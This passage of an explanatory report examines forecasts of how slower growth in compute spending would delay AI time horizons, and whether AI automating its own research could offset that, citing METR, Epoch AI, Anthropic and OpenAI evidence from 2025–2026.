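In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues turned this concern into a model of how much a compute slowdown would delay AI. They start from the idea that a model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the level of its algorithms, A. If the relationship is a power law with exponent γ (gamma), the growth rates are related by:

g_Y = γ · (g_C + g_A)

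These growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiple. Compute that quadruples every year has a growth rate of 1.39. Half that rate is 0.69, which means doubling every year.

The next step explains where better algorithms come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, so the model uses experimental compute as the effort, E, in the research equation. In the long run, algorithms then improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, g, and the result is:

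g_Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

The terms in front of g are constants, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, time horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

With these values, better algorithms account for almost half of the growth in time horizons. The model's boldest assumption is that algorithmic progress also depends on growth in compute. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate even as compute growth slowed, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by only about a quarter.

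The researchers tested the first step on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms but differ in size and training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give straight lines with the same slope. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

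Once each family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in the 30 data points. The largest models fell a little below the line. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. When the researchers instead counted the compute that a well-balanced training run would need to reach the same loss, the share explained rose to 94.9%.

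This reasonably supports a constant γ, though the evidence comes from only two families, and a slightly bent curve fitted even better. It does not support the other half of the model, because comparing models that share the same algorithms cannot show what makes algorithms improve.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They predict that a model will first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

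A faster starting pace makes the delays much shorter. Suppose time horizons are now 16 hours and double every four months. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take 3.4 doublings.

| What happens to growth | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep their old rates | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Compute growth halves, algorithms keep their old rate | 5.4 months | 18 months |
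| Both growth rates halve | 8 months | 27 months |

If the same model can complete only three-hour tasks at 80% reliability, task length must double 5.8 times to reach a month at that reliability. That takes 23 months at the old pace and 46 months at half that pace.

### How steady is the link?

Whitfill and colleagues checked what would happen if progress depended on human researchers as well as compute, and OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But a company that cuts back on chips would probably also hire fewer people, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

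A bigger problem is that time horizons recently grew much faster than compute. *METR time horizons*, an online essay, notes that both had historically grown by a factor of three or four a year. In 2024–25, time horizons grew about tenfold a year, nearly twice as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale, but compute growth did not accelerate to match. The essay credits reinforcement learning, which improved models while using a small fraction of total training compute.

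Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three measures of AI capability, models that reason at length started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. If the faster pace lasts, the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth has risen and the forecast is too slow. But if it was a one-off gain, progress could slow even while compute keeps growing.

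OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since September 2025, to at least $750 billion by 2030. In the model, even a large increase like this gains limited time. As with a doubled research budget, buying twice as much compute in every future year would bring each milestone forward only by the time compute takes to double. If growth has slowed to one doubling a year, that is one year.

Newer measurements matter more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut some recent estimates by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the doubling time at roughly four months. If time horizons had reached 16 hours by March 2026, they would reach a month by mid-2028 even in the slowest row of the table, earlier than the 2029 date Whitfill and colleagues gave for a world without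 a slowdown.

The starting point for these forecasts is also uncertain. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A forecast that starts from this estimate has to extend the trend beyond the range METR can measure reliably.

### When AI does the research

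Whitfill and colleagues assumed that only compute limits research. This rules out the main way around a spending limit, in which AI systems would do more and more of the research themselves and each improvement would make them better at finding the next.

The research equation shows how strong this feedback has to be. Suppose research effort is E = X · A^φ, where X is everything money has to supply, such as people and chips. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much better algorithms add to research effort by making AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. Substituting this into the equation gives:

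(1/A) · dA/dt = c · X^λ · A^(λφ − β)

Now hold X fixed, so that spending buys no further people or chips. If λφ is less than β, growth slows as the technology advances. If λφ is greater than β, growth speeds up without any increase in X, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Dividing by β gives the strength of the feedback loop:

s = (λ/β) · φ, with self-sustaining acceleration if s > 1

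Suppose AI did all the research, and doubling algorithmic efficiency let a company run twice as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. Then φ would be 1 and λ would have to exceed β. If the researchers also became more capable, φ could be higher.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still partly offset slower spending growth. If X grows at a constant rate, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithms by 1/(1 − s). With s at 0.5, algorithms would improve twice as fast as without the loop, enough to make up for X growing half as fast. Time horizons would still grow somewhat more slowly, because growth in training compute would slow too.

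The value of λ/β is uncertain. If research effort triples every year, the long-run formula gives a ratio of 1.0 when algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and 2.1 when they become 10 times as efficient. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect cover that whole range, partly because some count only initial training and others also count later improvements.

### Do better researchers need more chips?

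Much of the disagreement about φ is over experiments. An AI researcher may have thousands of ideas a day, but testing each one on a large model takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

If a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, expanding its list of ideas from 200 to 20,000 does not let it run more experiments. It might choose better ones, but if only the number of experiments mattered, φ would be close to zero. Labour might instead be able to replace compute smoothly. In the estimates for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues cite, labour has about two-thirds of the weight in research. If AI supplied all the labour, φ would be about 0.67 and s about 0.64, still too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

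However, better algorithms also let researchers run experiments with less compute, because training a model of a given ability takes less. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, the same chips will support more experiments every year and φ can return to 1 or above. If they have to test each idea on models close in size to the largest ones, the saving disappears as those models grow. Some past advances, including the transformer, showed their full value only at large scale. An attempt to estimate from past prices how easily labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

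Other parts of the work could also hold research back, as Amdahl's law implies. If AI researchers can improve only one of two processes that each use half the training compute, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of fast progress that ends once the part AI cannot improve uses most of the compute.

Nathan Lambert expects the messier parts of research to be the obstacle. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he argues that researchers depend on examining data and on intuition about which large experiments to try, while AI systems are best at improving a narrow score by trial and error. A commenter replied that the forecast he was criticising already assumed AI would first have to outperform people at the whole job, including the messy parts. On that view, Lambert's argument bears more on when AI can take over research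 than on what happens afterwards.

Cheaper experiments have not been enough on their own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further one-percent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. Experiments this small do not need a huge data centre, but when METR gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to work on the same problem, they made only small contributions. However, the models started from a design that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone.

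### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop using points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reported gains among AI engineers, they roughly estimated the actual increase at 9% per point, which corresponds to an s of 0.6. They found signs that the effect was growing.

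They also point out that more capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. This second loop adds to the research loop, which might then not need to reach 1 by itself. But the second loop is slower because chips have to be manufactured and facilities built, and it weakens if customers stop paying more for better models. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call its estimates "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

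In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% and 15% figures imply that it would need to be only 1.7 times as strong.

Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that the models could complete tasks that take a person up to about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. That limit was no higher in July 2026 than over the first seven months of the year. Based on general benchmark scores, he would have expected a model from that period to handle tasks of about four hours. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. Researchers may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the success rate flat.

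OpenAI's researchers find the models useful. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, which would come to $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Replacing human effort with AI still takes money and chips, although each dollar may buy more research than before. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

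The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

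That finding answers a doubt Todd raised earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he suggested that the jump in ability with Claude Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, and AI handles such tasks better than open-ended research. Outsiders also cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI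 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster.

Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, and AI caused the whole acceleration, a 12-fold rise in productivity made progress 1.9 times as fast. Each doubling of productivity would have sped up progress by only about 20%. This would be expected if experiments or other steps were holding the work back. But people often overestimate such gains, and recent improvements may not yet have reached finished models. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

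A loop with s at 0.5 could eventually double the rate of algorithmic progress and then add nothing more, so a doubled pace does not show whether the loop can sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with its own model, in which progress can be fast without being self-sustaining, and can become self-sustaining before anyone sees it accelerate. Forecasters therefore need to know whether each gain in AI ability speeds up research by more than the last one did.

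Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that simply extending a compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the loop keeps strengthening, which Naam disputes. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

### How forecasters treat investment

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, gives automated research the largest role. As the commenter on Lambert's essay summarises the scenario, AI that can do all of a research engineer's coding speeds up AI research about 5-fold, and AI that beats people at the whole of research speeds it up about 25-fold. The second figure assumes the equivalent of about 8 million workers running on a fifth of the company's compute. The forecast already includes steep diminishing returns to labour, since that many workers produce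 only a 25-fold speedup. Once AI can outdo people at the whole of research, progress depends much less on whether investors keep paying for larger data centres.

Toby Ord puts more weight on the cost of each further gain. He thinks developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it uses as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, unless researchers find a new method worth scaling up. He also thinks METR's time horizons could keep rising for a while because developers are spending more on running each model, a cost not included in the time horizon. In that case, progress could look steady on METR's chart while each step became more expensive.

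Epoch AI's compute forecasts start from the supply of chips, electricity and money, which makes them easier to check than most. But turning a compute forecast into an AI forecast requires an assumption such as the one Whitfill and colleagues make about algorithms.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, who decide for themselves how much weight to give investment. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study with the institute in which experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of past predictions, estimated the chance that AI progress, measured in effective compute, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The later finding at Anthropic makes those figures look low, though it concerns one company and a different measure.

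In the institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is much harder than completing month-long software tasks, so the dates do not directly contradict the shorter forecasts.

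*METR Time Horizons* describes an older view inside AI companies that AGI would probably arrive either during the rapid growth in computing power or much later. Continuing that growth after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, and once it stopped, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would fall. On this view, a small difference in the current pace can move a forecast by many years. If progress were slightly slower, a company that would have automated its research in 2029 might not finish before the boom ended, and would then need another decade of slower progress.

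The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do by the time spending growth slows. Naam takes OpenAI's 15-minute tasks as evidence that automated research is still far away. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose argument appears in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models took about three years to go from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem. But mathematicians can check a proof without training a large model, so AI research may progress more slowly than mathematics did if experiments are the bottleneck.

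An actual slowdown in chip supply would help test the central assumption of Whitfill and colleagues. If memory shortages slowed compute growth in 2027 and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that assumption would be wrong. METR would need longer tasks to measure the slowdown's effect on time horizons.
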